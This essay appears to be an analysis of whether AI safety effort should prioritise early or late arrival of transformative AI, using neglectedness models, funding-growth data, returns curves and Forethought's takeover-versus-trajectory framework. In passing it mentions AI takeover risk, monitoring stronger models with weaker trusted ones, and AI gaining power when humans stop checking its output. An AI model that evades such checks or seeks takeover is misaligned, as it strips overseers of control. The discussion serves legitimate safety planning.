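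The 3.3 is a product of median estimates from a handful of colleagues, and Cotton-Barratt warned that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the answer. The estimates also compare what were then the next two decades with the five decades after them, so someone choosing today between preparing for AI arrival in 2028 and in 2033 would need new inputs for the same formula. The probability ratio could now be close to 1, and unless the field grows very fast, total work will increase far less than tenfold in five extra years.

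### What the calculation takes for granted

Cotton-Barratt's ratio treats everyone else's contribution as fixed. In a December 2014 post, he called this assumption "unresponsive funding" and explained that it could fail in either direction. Work on a problem can convince others that the problem is worth their time, or it can use up the best opportunities and lead others to contribute less. He wrote in the 2015 report that he did not think the assumption was accurate, and he added a second model in which present work leads to more work later.

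The ratio also counts each unit of work towards only one problem, so a containment method that helped in 2030 and again in 2050 would count towards S or L but not both. This simplification suited Cotton-Barratt's purpose, because he had in mind a portfolio of separate efforts for the two periods, but it undervalues projects that would help whenever AI arrived.

The model leaves out worlds in which AI doesn't arrive by 2085, because Cotton-Barratt thought current work was likely to matter less in them. Leaving them out doesn't change the ratio, but it means the 18% is the chance of arrival by 2035 given that AI arrives by 2085. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI doesn't arrive by 2085, the overall chance of arrival by 2035 is 0.8 × 18%, or about 14%. Putting 14% into the formula (1 − p)/p would give a break-even multiplier of about 6, which is too high because it treats worlds without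 AI as worlds where work on the AI-later problem helps.

Both probabilities are meant to include the chance that humanity faces the problem at all. The risk of a war or pandemic that stops AI development would lower p(L) more than p(S), since there is more time for one to happen before the later period.

The derivation of logarithmic returns assumes that the problem has a solution. When asked about this in the comments on his 2014 post, Cotton-Barratt said to multiply the value of the work by the probability that the problem is solvable. This affects the comparison if a solution is less likely to be possible by an early deadline. Ord had discussed the delays that arise when research has many stages that must be completed in sequence, though he was less certain of this effect than of the others in his essay. If such delays made a solution half as likely to be possible by 2035 as by the later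 deadline, the 3.3 would fall to about 1.7.

### The author's conclusions

Cotton-Barratt was hesitant to take such crude models at face value. He thought they gave solid reason to believe only that neither problem was several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other. He wrote that the models "weakly suggest" more focus on AI that comes soon. He also thought better estimates of the inputs would be valuable, because few people had studied those inputs and the first guesses might be easy to improve.

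The ratio of 3.3 compares whole areas of work, but projects within an area differ widely. In *Factoring cost effectiveness*, Cotton-Barratt splits a project's value per unit of resources into the value of its area and a "leverage ratio", which is how good the project is relative to its area. (Forethought uses "leverage" differently.) At a ratio of 3.3, a late-world project five times as good as the average for its area would beat an average early-world project. A funder who accepted every number in the report could therefore still have good reason to fund some late-world work.

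Because explicit models can be brittle, Cotton-Barratt also considered whether people would neglect early AI if nobody corrected for it. He thought that a preference for close, concrete problems might draw too many people to early scenarios, but that fear of looking foolish might keep them away. Even if a 1% chance of early arrival was a reasonable estimate, the chance would probably seem far lower in hindsight, perhaps zero, if early AI didn't arrive. It is hard to ask anyone to spend 20 years on work that will very likely look like a waste afterwards. He thought the fear of looking foolish was probably the stronger effect, which agreed with his tentative conclusion from the models.

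He did see a danger in preparing for early AI on a large scale. If so many people worked on it that the field seemed confident AI was coming soon, and AI then didn't arrive, it could be harder to get attention for the more likely case of later arrival. He thought it should be possible to guard against this.

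## How does growth in safety resources change the weights?

Cotton-Barratt's first model relied on a guess that AI safety would receive ten times as much work by a late deadline as by an early one. A planner who assumes a growth rate can calculate that ratio for any two dates.

Let R be the total resources people have put into the problem so far. If this total grows at a constant rate g, it will be R × e^(gT) after T years. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal impact of work is therefore proportional to e^(−gT). The planner multiplies the probability of each arrival date by this weight.

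The impact multiplier then depends only on the number of years between the two dates. The first two arrival dates in Forethought's note are the end of 2027 and the end of 2035, eight years apart. If total resources grow by 10% a year (g = 0.095), the total in 2035 will be 1.1^8, or about 2.1, times the total in 2027. At 25% a year (g = 0.223), it will be about 6 times as large. If AI must arrive on one of these two dates, early-world work has the higher expected value when the probability of arrival in 2027 is above 32% with 10% growth, or above 14% with 25% growth.

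The same weights can be applied to a full probability distribution over arrival dates. If safety resources grow 25% a year, each US presidential term in Kokotajlo's forecast gets 1/2.4 of the weight of the term before it. If all dates after the third term count as a single term, the current term's share rises from 28% to roughly 61%, and the later shares fall to 31%, 5% and 4%. Levin's leverage figures gave the current term almost the same share, 60%. With 10% growth, the current term's share rises only to 43%.

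### When today's work also compounds

The weight e^(−gT) assumes that a unit of work done today is still one unit when AI arrives. But a recruit may train other recruits, an institution may expand, and invested money earns a return. If present work compounds at rate k, one unit becomes e^(kT) units after T years. Each of those is worth e^(−gT), so the weight becomes

e^((k − g)T).

When the value of present work grows at the same rate as safety resources (k = g), it stays the same fraction of the total, so the arrival date doesn't affect its weight. When k is above g, later dates get more weight. If resources grow at 25% a year, growth of 10% a year in present work lowers the multiplier for 2027 over 2035 from 6 to 2.8. If present work instead grows at 25% and resources at 10%, 2035 gets 2.8 times the weight of 2027, and work aimed at the early date has the higher expected value only if the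 probability of arrival in 2027 is above 74%.

Figures for g and k are easy to confuse. Forethought's figure of 10–25% annual growth is for the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Governments, companies and universities also pay for AI safety, so g could be much higher. The community's growth is a better guide to k, though still a rough one. It includes people who would have joined without being recruited, so the growth that one extra recruiter causes may be far smaller. A movement can also die out or drift away from its original values, which lowers k further.

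### Cotton-Barratt's second model

Cotton-Barratt's first model sets k to zero. His second takes the opposite extreme and assumes that growth depends entirely on the work already done on a problem, so someone who raises that total by 1% leaves it 1% higher than it would otherwise have been at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% higher total adds the same amount to the chance of success at any date, so the value of the extra work does not depend on when the deadline falls.

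What remains is the size of the existing stock of work. Suppose people have put 100 researcher-years into making AI safe if it comes soon and 300 into making it safe if it comes later. One more year raises the first total by 1% and the second by a third of 1%. If h(S) and h(L) are the amounts of past work on the two problems, the ratio of values is

v(S) / v(L) = [p(S) / p(L)] × [h(L) / h(S)].

The median estimate of the probability ratio was 0.22, as before. Five researchers estimated that the later problem had received between 1 and 10 times as much past work as the earlier one, with a median of 3. Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes late-world work about 1.5 times as valuable as early-world work. In the first model, early-world work was 3.3 times as valuable as late-world work. Either of the two highest estimates of past work, 6.5 and 10, would make early-world work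 more valuable in this model too.

Cotton-Barratt considered the second model's assumptions unrealistic because they ignore that a field's growth comes partly from outside events and eventually levels off. Each omission favours late-world work. The model also assumes that work on one problem does nothing to attract people to the other, and he could not tell which problem this assumption favoured. He built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that work on the later problem is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work, and that people doing it should design it for that purpose.

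### Growth first, research later

Ord argued for a similar order of work in 2014. He favored postponing direct research because of nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance which work will be useful, but he identified three kinds of work that benefit from starting early.

He called the first "course setting". A field may be training specialists in one danger when it needs people who can work on any of several, and the sooner someone notices, the less effort is wasted. The second is self-improvement, which for a person might mean a degree and for an organisation better management or a lower risk of collapse. A lasting improvement helps in every later year. The third is growth, through fundraising, investment or persuading others to join. Money, influence and willing people also stay useful when plans change, unlike research on what turns out to be the wrong danger.

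Ord thought it quite plausible that growth or course setting multiplied the value of an hour's work by ten. He wrote that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He still favored some early direct research, to find out whether a danger was credible, win academic respect and give fundraisers something concrete to show. In each case the research was worth doing because it helped the field grow or choose its direction.

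Ord gave no period for the hundred hours, but he was writing about AI that seemed 25 to 35 years away. Growing a hundredfold in 30 years requires growth of 16.6% a year. At that rate, an hour spent today becomes about six hours by 2038, Ord's current median, and fewer than two by 2030, Kokotajlo's median. The shorter timeline alone therefore makes the case for building first and doing the research later much weaker.

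Ord's other qualifications also matter more over a short period. He expected a movement to grow by double-digit percentages only until it had reached the people most naturally interested. He also warned that very fast growth may change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He still defends long-term building in *Broad Timelines* (2026), where he argues that field-building, foundational research and the growth of organisations keep much of their expected value and often have more leverage if AI arrives late.

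### How fast are safety resources growing?

About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. The total was up from about 400 in 2022, which implies growth of 40% a year, though part of the increase may come from more thorough counting. Technical staff numbers since 2010 fit a curve that rises by 21% a year. Over eight years, staff numbers would multiply by 4.6 at 21% a year and by nearly 15 at 40%.

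Such counts depend heavily on who qualifies. The 2025 figure includes only 25 people at OpenAI. Six months later, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted some 200 full-time safety staff there and about 373 across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. The 373 make up 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce. The 2025 figure also misses most of the many academics who do safety research without belonging to a self-described AI safety organisation.

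Published research has grown faster than staff. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 370 AI safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025, and the first two conferences of 2026 accepted 999. Known safety organisations or funders were involved in five of the nine safety papers accepted in 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. Most of the growth now comes from outside the field's own institutions. This is evidence that k is well below g, because the field has not paid for most of its new researchers.

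Money has grown faster than any other safety resource. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). That would be a sixfold rise in two years, which would take eight years at 25% annual growth. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose giving adds up to about $0.57 billion in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Those totals count some grants twice, and $250 million of the 2026 figure is an estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

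A planner can't use these annual increases as g, because g is the growth of the accumulated total. The following illustration uses four paths for annual giving. It ignores everything before 2025 and treats each dollar as equally useful whenever someone gives it.

| Annual giving | Total by end of 2027 | Total by end of 2035 | Multiplier | Early-world work wins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the 2025 level throughout, with no rise in 2026 | $1.7bn | $6.3bn | 3.7 | 21% |
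| Rises in 2026, then returns to the 2025 level | $3.0bn | $7.6bn | 2.5 | 28% |
| Rises in 2026 and stays there | $4.3bn | $19bn | 4.5 | 18% |
| Rises in 2026, then grows 25% a year | $4.7bn | $62bn | 13 | 7% |

If giving stays at its 2026 level, the total by the end of 2027 will be two and a half times what it would have been without the rise. An extra dollar will then do less than half as much good if AI arrives by that date, so early arrival is much less neglected than it was. But its advantage over arrival in 2035 rises from 3.7 to 4.5, because the later world gets ten years of higher giving and the early world gets two. The advantage shrinks only if giving falls back soon after 2026.

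All four paths assume that giving depends on the calendar, but it may depend more on how close AI seems. Coefficient Giving's first reason for expanding is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. If AI arrives at the end of 2027, the months before should bring alarming evidence and more money, but funders may relax if AI is still eight years further off. Suppose giving reached $10 billion in 2027 in the early world and stayed at the 2026 level in the late one. The multiplier would fall from 4.5 to 1.5, and early-world work would need a probability of 39%.

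However, money that arrives late is hard to turn into safety work. Coefficient Giving considers a dollar today worth more than a dollar in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. It is itself limited by staff time. A grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, and one of $68 million to Epoch AI covers three, so some of the money committed in 2026 will pay for work done after 2027. Training also takes time. Research fellowships were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the field's total staff a year earlier, and few of them will be experienced researchers by the end of 2027.

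Funding for AI safety may grow much larger. Someone hiring for Coefficient Giving writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people are available to choose the projects. The technology site TNW reported a projection of about $37 billion a year in new giving, to all causes, from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's founders and employees. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would be twice the total for 2026. The new money would mostly help in worlds where AI arrives late. But the wealth depends on the valuations of AI companies, which a long delay in AI's arrival could lower.

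The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors, and that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. A few newcomers have appeared since, including the chip company Nvidia, which in October promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

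Attention has had a clearer effect on politics. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI safety supporters put money into the American midterm campaigns. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) found that the safety groups had become a major source of campaign funds, while a rival group that had started with more than $100 million to oppose regulation reported no new donations in the third quarter. The winners of those elections take their seats in January 2027. They would have less than a year to pass and enforce a law before the end of 2027, but nearly nine years before the end of 2035. Political attention has therefore probably done more for the world where AI arrives later.

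### If AI does much of the safety work

Funders could turn money into safety work much faster if they could hire AI. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a job, a funder can assign it to any number of equally skilled copies without having to find and train them. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI in their safety work. The idea is that when AI begins to automate AI research, a company moves much of the AI labour from making AI more capable to making it safe.

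If AI adds the same large amount of safety work in both worlds, it removes most of the early world's advantage. Suppose human work would total 10 units by a late deadline and 1 unit by an early one, which gives early-world work a multiplier of 10. Adding 20 units of AI work to each raises the totals to 30 and 21. The multiplier falls to 1.4, and the probability at which early-world work breaks even rises from 9% to 41%. An extra unit of human work then does a third as much good as before in the late world and a twenty-first as much in the early one.

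The early and late worlds may not get equal amounts of AI labour. Forethought expects that if AI research is automated by 2027, capabilities will then improve so quickly that people will have little time to use AI labour while they can still control it. If AI arrives in 2045, they may have a lot of it for a long time. With 20 units of AI work in the early world and 200 in the late one, the totals are 21 and 210, and the ratio is ten to one again. Once AI does most of the work, the multiplier depends almost entirely on how much AI labour each world gets, rather than on growth in the number of human researchers.

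A company might also not redirect any of the labour. As of February 2026, none of the three had committed to redirecting a particular share, and a company in a close race would be under pressure to keep its AI systems working on capabilities.

The sums above treat human and AI work as interchangeable, but some human work determines how much of the AI work people can use. As Cotra described, checking everything an AI system produces will slow the work down, but people who stop checking may give the system the power to take over. If only half of the 20 units of AI work can be trusted, the totals are 11 in the early world and 20 in the late one. A better method of checking that made another 5% of the AI work usable would add one unit in either world, as much as all the human work done by the early deadline. That unit would be worth 1.8 times as much in the early world as in the late one.

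The prospect of AI labour lowers the value of research that AI could soon do for itself, and raises the value of preparing to use AI safely. Until that labour is available, Cotra recommends concentrating on things that inherently take a long time.

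## How does the answer depend on the way returns diminish?

The ratio of 3.3 and the growth weights both assume logarithmic returns, so an extra unit of work is worth 1/x when everyone's work adds up to x. In the appendix to the 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the conclusions.

We can see how much the answer depends on how fast returns diminish by replacing 1/x with x^(−γ), where γ (gamma) sets the rate. At γ = 0, returns don't diminish at all. Kwa's example in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* is a huge pile of trash in a backyard, where spending twice as much removes about twice as much trash. At γ = 1, returns are logarithmic, and at higher values they diminish faster.

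In Cotton-Barratt's formula, only the resources factor changes. With his median of ten for that factor, the ratio of early to late value becomes

v(S) / v(L) = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10^γ.

| γ | Loss in value of an extra unit when total resources double | Early-world value relative to late-world value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1.04 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 10.4 |

The preference for early-world work disappears when γ is below about 0.48. That threshold depends on the resources estimate, which ranged from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 30 among the five researchers who gave one. Early-world work is preferred when γ is above 0.33 for a factor of 30, above 0.69 for a factor of 5, and above 3.3 for a factor of 1.4. A γ of 3.3 would mean that returns diminish far more steeply than anyone proposes.

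The shape of returns matters less to someone who thinks early arrival is fairly likely. If today's work is 1.5 times as relevant in the early world and that world has a probability above 40%, early-world work has the higher expected value at every γ of 0 or more.

### How fast do returns to research diminish?

Studies of research grants often report an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when funding rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, γ is 1 minus the elasticity. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science*, a study of highly successful researchers at one of the top American research institutions, found an elasticity of 0.33 for the number of papers, which gives a γ of 0.67. The papers' average quality fell as funding rose, with an elasticity of −0.11. If the value of research is the number of papers times their average quality, the combined elasticity is 0.22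 and γ is 0.78. For these two values of γ, the formula gives ratios of 1.5 and 2.0, which still favor early-world work but are lower than 3.3.

Mongeon (2016) compared the funding of 12,720 researchers in Québec with their later papers. Concentrating money on an elite generally brought diminishing returns in both the number of papers and their scientific impact. This is evidence against γ = 0, but it doesn't show whether γ is nearer 0.5 or 1.

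Curves of this kind can mislead. A case study by Calling Bullshit, a course on the misuse of data, examines one that the US National Institutes of Health fitted to its own grants. If review panels judge well, they give more money to researchers who can do more with it. The curve then mixes the effect of money with the effect of ability, and probably wouldn't predict what happens when a funder changes the size of someone's grant. If the ablest researchers get the most money, the measured elasticity is too high and γ is too low, so correcting for this would strengthen the case for early-world work.

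Grant studies also describe what happens when one person gets more money, while a growing field can hire more people. Evidence about whole fields is therefore more relevant to the model. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared the rule with data on drug approvals, historical research progress and experience curves, which show costs falling as an industry produces more, and judged that the data supported it. Kwa cites evidence that mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grew roughly exponentially, so each doubling of effort has produced about the same amount of progress.

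Returns could also diminish a little faster than logarithmically. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* uses α/x as the chance that the next unit of work solves a problem that is still unsolved after x units. But someone comparing deadlines today must also allow for the possibility that the problem will be solved before the total reaches x. The chance that it is still unsolved falls in proportion to x^(−α), so γ is 1 + α. With α = 0.25, the ratio rises from 3.3 to 5.9.

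Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, found one way for returns to diminish more slowly. The figures for his toy field of 100 problems imply a γ of about 0.86 between 200 and 1,000 units of work, and 0.49, almost exactly the break-even value, between 1,000 and 2,000. Returns diminish more slowly in the second range because each solved problem frees workers for the few that remain. With 200 problems, γ between 1,000 and 2,000 units is 0.93, so a value near 0.5 describes a field that is running out of problems. AI safety is not such a field, and Cotton-Barratt doubted that the toy field resembles real ones, which usually find new questions as they grow.

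No one has measured γ for AI safety. Evidence from other research suggests a range from about 0.7 to a little over 1, which is above the break-even value if the late world gets ten times the resources.

### Effort matters most near even odds

A power law has the odd consequence that marginal impact is greatest in the world with the fewest resources, even if success there is almost impossible. An S-shaped curve avoids this because the chance of success rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near certainty.

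Such a curve usually uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds P/(1 − P), where P is the chance of success. Suppose a research advance halves the odds of catastrophe. A risk of 99% falls to 98%, 50% falls to 33%, and 20% falls to 11%. The log-odds change by the same amount each time, but the advance prevents 17 percentage points of risk in the middle case and only one in the first.

Now let the log-odds of success rise with the logarithm of total resources:

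ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(x).

Here a sets how easy the problem is to begin with, and b sets how strongly the odds respond to a proportional increase in resources. The slope of this curve, and so the marginal impact of one more unit, is

b × P(1 − P) / x.

The factor 1/x is neglectedness, as before, and b × P(1 − P) is tractability. P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%.

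The S-curve is closely related to Cotton-Barratt's distribution, which spreads the probability evenly over a range on a logarithmic scale of difficulty. Spreading the probability in a particular bell shape over the same scale produces the S-curve, and a larger b makes the bell narrower.

The "near even odds" answer applies to proportional increases. Adding 1% to a field's resources does the most good when the chance of success is 50%. The answer is different for a fixed increase, because 1% of a small field is fewer people than 1% of a large one. On a single curve with b = 2, one extra researcher-year does the most good when the chance of success is 25%. When b is 1 or less, an extra researcher-year always does more good when the field's total resources are smaller, even if the chance of success is very low.

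### Are early worlds too hopeless to work on?

A common objection to preparing for early AI is that if it arrives very soon, people will almost certainly fail to make it safe, so they should work on worlds where they have a chance. The S-curve shows how bad the odds must be for this to hold. Suppose the late world gets ten times the resources and has a 50% chance of success, and b is the same in both worlds. If the early world has a 5% chance of success, the impact multiplier is

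10 × (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 1.9.

An extra unit of work still does nearly twice as much good in the early world, because the tenfold difference in resources outweighs the fivefold difference in P(1 − P). At a 1% chance of success, it does only 0.4 times as much good there, so the objection holds.

| Chance of success in the early world | Impact multiplier | Probability of early arrival at which early-world work breaks even |
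|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 72% |
| 2.6% | 1 | 50% |
| 5% | 1.9 | 34% |
| 10% | 3.6 | 22% |
| 25% | 7.5 | 12% |
| 50% | 10 | 9% |

So if the two worlds are equally likely, the objection holds only when the early chance of success is below 2.6%. The threshold is much higher if early arrival is improbable. With Cotton-Barratt's medians for probability and relevance, early-world work is worth less than late-world work whenever the early chance of success is below about 8%, and at 5% the full ratio is only 0.63. A smaller gap in resources also raises the threshold. If the late world gets 4.5 times the resources, as it would if annual giving stayed at its 2026 level until 2035, the threshold for equally likely worlds is 5.9%.

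Few published estimates are that bleak. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, but a 30% chance of success would still give a multiplier of 8.4. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky argues that humanity has a real chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field of existential-risk research barely grows and produces no surprising insights. He places the world in the part of the curve where events could go many ways and extra effort is worth most.

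The multiplier also depends on why the early world's odds are poor. Suppose its only disadvantage is that it gets a tenth of the resources. If ten times the resources would raise the chance of success from 5% to 50%, there must be a 45% chance that the problem's difficulty lies within that tenfold range. But by Cotton-Barratt's rough test, a planner who is very unsure of the difficulty gives no tenfold range more than a 30% chance. If that planner expects a 50% chance of success in the late world, the early chance must be at least 20%, and the multiplier is at least 6.4.

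A shortage of resources alone therefore can't explain a chance of 1%. The most plausible additional cause is the faster progress that Forethought expects if AI automates research early. Many plans for preventing takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones, and these plans work less well when capabilities jump. On the other hand, an early system would probably descend from today's models. Forethought thinks these may be unusually safe because companies first train them on human text, from which they learn a good deal about human values.

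### Do riskier worlds offer more to gain?

Some people argue that the greater danger of early arrival can instead favor working on it, because there is more risk to remove. On the S-curve with equal resources, extra work achieves more in the riskier early world only when that world's chance of success is closer to 50% than the late world's. If the late world has a 90% chance of success, the early world's chance must be between 10% and 90%. If the late world's chance is 50% or lower, extra work always achieves less in a riskier early world, and only that world's smaller resources can make up for the difference.

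Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022), a public forecasting question about artificial general intelligence, provides risk estimates for different arrival dates. In November 2025, forecasters put the risk at 50% if AGI arrived in 2025–29, 28% if it arrived in the 2030s and 16% if it arrived in 2040–59. P(1 − P) is then 0.25, 0.20 and 0.13, so tractability in the earliest period is 1.2 times that in the second and 1.9 times that in the third. Greater danger therefore favours early-world work, but much less than a tenfold difference in resources would. The forecasts are weak evidence, since the question isn't due to resolve until 2125, when few of the forecasters will be alive to be scored.

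In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated how the risk varies with political will, from 7% under Plan A, in which international cooperation buys ten years for safety work, to 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk. The risk is 11 times as high under Plan E, but P(1 − P) is only 2.9 times as high. Greenblatt recommended concentrating on Plans C and D, which fall between these extremes. In Plan C, the leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a mostly indifferent company does what it can with limited computing power.

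The claim is strongest for optimists, who think both worlds are fairly safe. If they are right, P is close to 1 and tractability is nearly proportional to risk. For example, tractability is 4.6 times as high in a world with a 10% risk as in one with a 2% risk.

Both arguments also depend on whether a probability like 50% means that the outcome is still open or that it is already settled and nobody knows which way. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* illustrates the difference with a council vote, where lobbying is worth more if the members are still undecided. In the formula, a planner should average P(1 − P) over the possibilities, which always gives a lower figure than putting the average P into the formula. If a 50% chance of success is an even chance that the true probability is 1% or 99%, the average of P(1 − P) is about 0.01, and effort is worth about a twenty-fifth of what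 it would be if the outcome were open.

The same correction weakens the case for work on a world with a 5% chance of success. That figure might combine a 90% chance that the world is practically lost, with a 0.1% chance of success, and a 10% chance that it has a 50% chance of success. The multiplier then falls from 1.9 to about 1.0, if the late world's 50% reflects an outcome that is still open.

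### Time limits and thresholds

So far b has been the same in both worlds. Cutting it to a tenth in the early world would cancel a tenfold difference in resources. A gap that large falls within the range Kwa allows for most problems, but assuming it requires a specific reason. The obvious reason is that some work takes a fixed amount of time no matter how many people do it.

Suppose that in the early world AI arrives in any year from 2027 to 2030 with equal probability, and that a project helps only if it finishes before the year AI arrives. A three-year project that starts in January 2027 helps only if AI arrives in 2030, so it keeps a quarter of its early-world value, and a multiplier of 10 becomes 2.5. A one-year project keeps three quarters of its value, so its multiplier is 7.5. Shortening the three-year project to two years would double its early-world value but barely change its late-world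 value. Preparation that removes a delay, such as agreeing on a test procedure before anyone needs it, may therefore be worth more than extra staff.

Research is partly sequential because people learn from failure. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* formally models a researcher who thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. A failed attempt may mean that the idea was bad or that the problem is hard, and the best search alternates between trying new ideas and going back to abandoned ones. A hundred people working for a month could try many ideas at once, but they couldn't use next month's failures to choose among them.

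Other problems require a minimum amount of work. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a predictable part that requires 1,000 units. If the early world will reach only 900 units in total, an extra unit achieves nothing. But if the early world will reach 1,100 and the late world 11,000, then 100 and 10,000 units are left for the unknown part, and the multiplier is 100 instead of 10. A planner who thought early totals of 900 and 1,100 equally likely would get an average multiplier of 50. A threshold is therefore a reason against early-world work only if the planner is confident that the field will fall well short of it.

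That could be the case for AI safety. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* considers whether making AI safe is a problem on the scale of the Apollo programme, which cost about $200 billion in today's money. If making AI safe required at least that much, neither the roughly $4 billion that the largest funders might give by the end of 2027 nor the $19 billion they might give by the end of 2035 would be nearly enough. Philanthropy could then help mainly by getting companies and governments to spend much more, and they would have more time to do so in the late world.

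A neglected problem may also lack organisations that can use money. One commenter on Kwa's post considered adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, but rejected it after finding no organisations working on it. Donors can pay people to start organisations, but that takes time. Forethought expects a shortage of skilled people if AI research is automated by 2027, and doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by then. It considers early arrival a better focus for experienced researchers and policymakers, who can start at once, than for funders. In the same early world, b can thus be high for one kind of resource and low for another.

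Work aimed at early AI arrival has an offsetting advantage, because it is easier to target. In *Timelines to what?*, Levin points out that if AI comes soon, planners probably already know which countries and companies will build it, roughly what techniques they will use, and who will be in political office. Researchers preparing for late arrival have to guess at all of these. Forethought adds that safety researchers' existing ties to the leading companies make those companies more likely to adopt new safety methods. A government takeover of AI development or a shift to China would weaken those ties.

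Cotton-Barratt's relevance factor of 1.5 already includes part of this advantage, knowing which techniques will matter. The five estimates behind that factor ranged from 0.5 to 3. Under logarithmic returns, using those estimates instead of 1.5 would move the ratio from 3.3 to anywhere between 1.1 and 6.6. Having colleagues inside the companies is a separate benefit and can justify a higher b, but also raising b for knowing the techniques would count that knowledge twice.

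## What if success is worth more in some worlds than in others?

The calculations so far treat success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. But reducing the risk of AI takeover by a percentage point is worth more if the future without a takeover would be better. If people kept control of AI in 2027 and a dozen of them then used it to subjugate everyone else, preventing the AI takeover would have achieved much less than it seemed to.

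In their January 2026 note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill tried to estimate how much this matters. They distinguish "takeover impact", which comes from making AI takeover less likely, from "trajectory impact", which comes from making the future better if no takeover happens.

### Risk reduced and value added

Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover, and let K be the value of the future if humanity avoids it, on a scale where 0 is the value after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The expected value is P × K, the area of a rectangle with sides P and K. Raising either one by a given amount therefore adds more value when the other is larger.

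A project that changes P from P_b to P_x and K from K_b to K_x therefore adds

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

This formula appears in a footnote to Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter edition of the note. The first term is takeover impact, which is the reduction in takeover risk times the value of the future without takeover. The second term is trajectory impact, which is the value added times the chance of avoiding takeover.

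Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of avoiding takeover, and that the future would be worth 0.3 if it does. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Raising the value of that future from 0.30 to 0.31 adds 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. Work on preventing takeover is therefore worth more in worlds where the future would otherwise go well, and work on improving the future is worth more in worlds where takeover is unlikely.

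### Three arrival dates

Taylor and MacAskill compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies is very likely the first to achieve this. Most of the progress that follows comes from better software, so capabilities rise very fast. Governments and most industries have barely begun to use AI, and no binding international agreement covers it.

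In the 2035 world, the leader is still probably American but could well be Chinese, and rivals or a government project may have overtaken today's top companies. Society has had about a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's. In the 2045 world, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI has long been part of ordinary economic life.

The later automation comes, the more slowly AI capabilities are expected to rise afterwards. AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. Software is the fastest route and probably the one AI will automate earliest. Also, if each improvement is hard to make, automation will arrive later and progress after it will be slower. Slower progress gives institutions more warning.

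Extra years also allow more research in fields such as philosophy and the design of institutions. But they also leave more time for a war or an engineered pandemic before anyone has AI good enough to prevent one. Taylor and MacAskill also expect authoritarian countries, above all China, to control more of the future if AI comes late.

### The four factors

To put numbers on K, Forethought's note assumes that nearly all the expected value of the future lies in the chance of reaching a "near-best" one. Four kinds of failure within about a century would make that very unlikely:

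- Fewer than 20 people end up controlling approximately all of the world's resources, for example through an AI-assisted coup.
- Another catastrophe, most likely a war or a pandemic, kills everyone or leaves the survivors less democratic and less cooperative.
- Too few of the people with power have good enough values, meaning values that would converge on near-best ones after careful reflection.
- People do have good enough values but fail to act on them well. They might fix their values too early, or AI-made propaganda might corrupt them. Groups with different values might also fail to strike deals that would give each group most of what it wants.

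The estimate multiplies the chances of avoiding each failure. Each chance is conditional on there having been no AI takeover and on humanity having avoided the failures higher on the list. A society that got through a very fast transition in 2027 without a takeover, a coup or a war would have shown unusual competence, so Taylor gives it a somewhat higher probability on the last factor.

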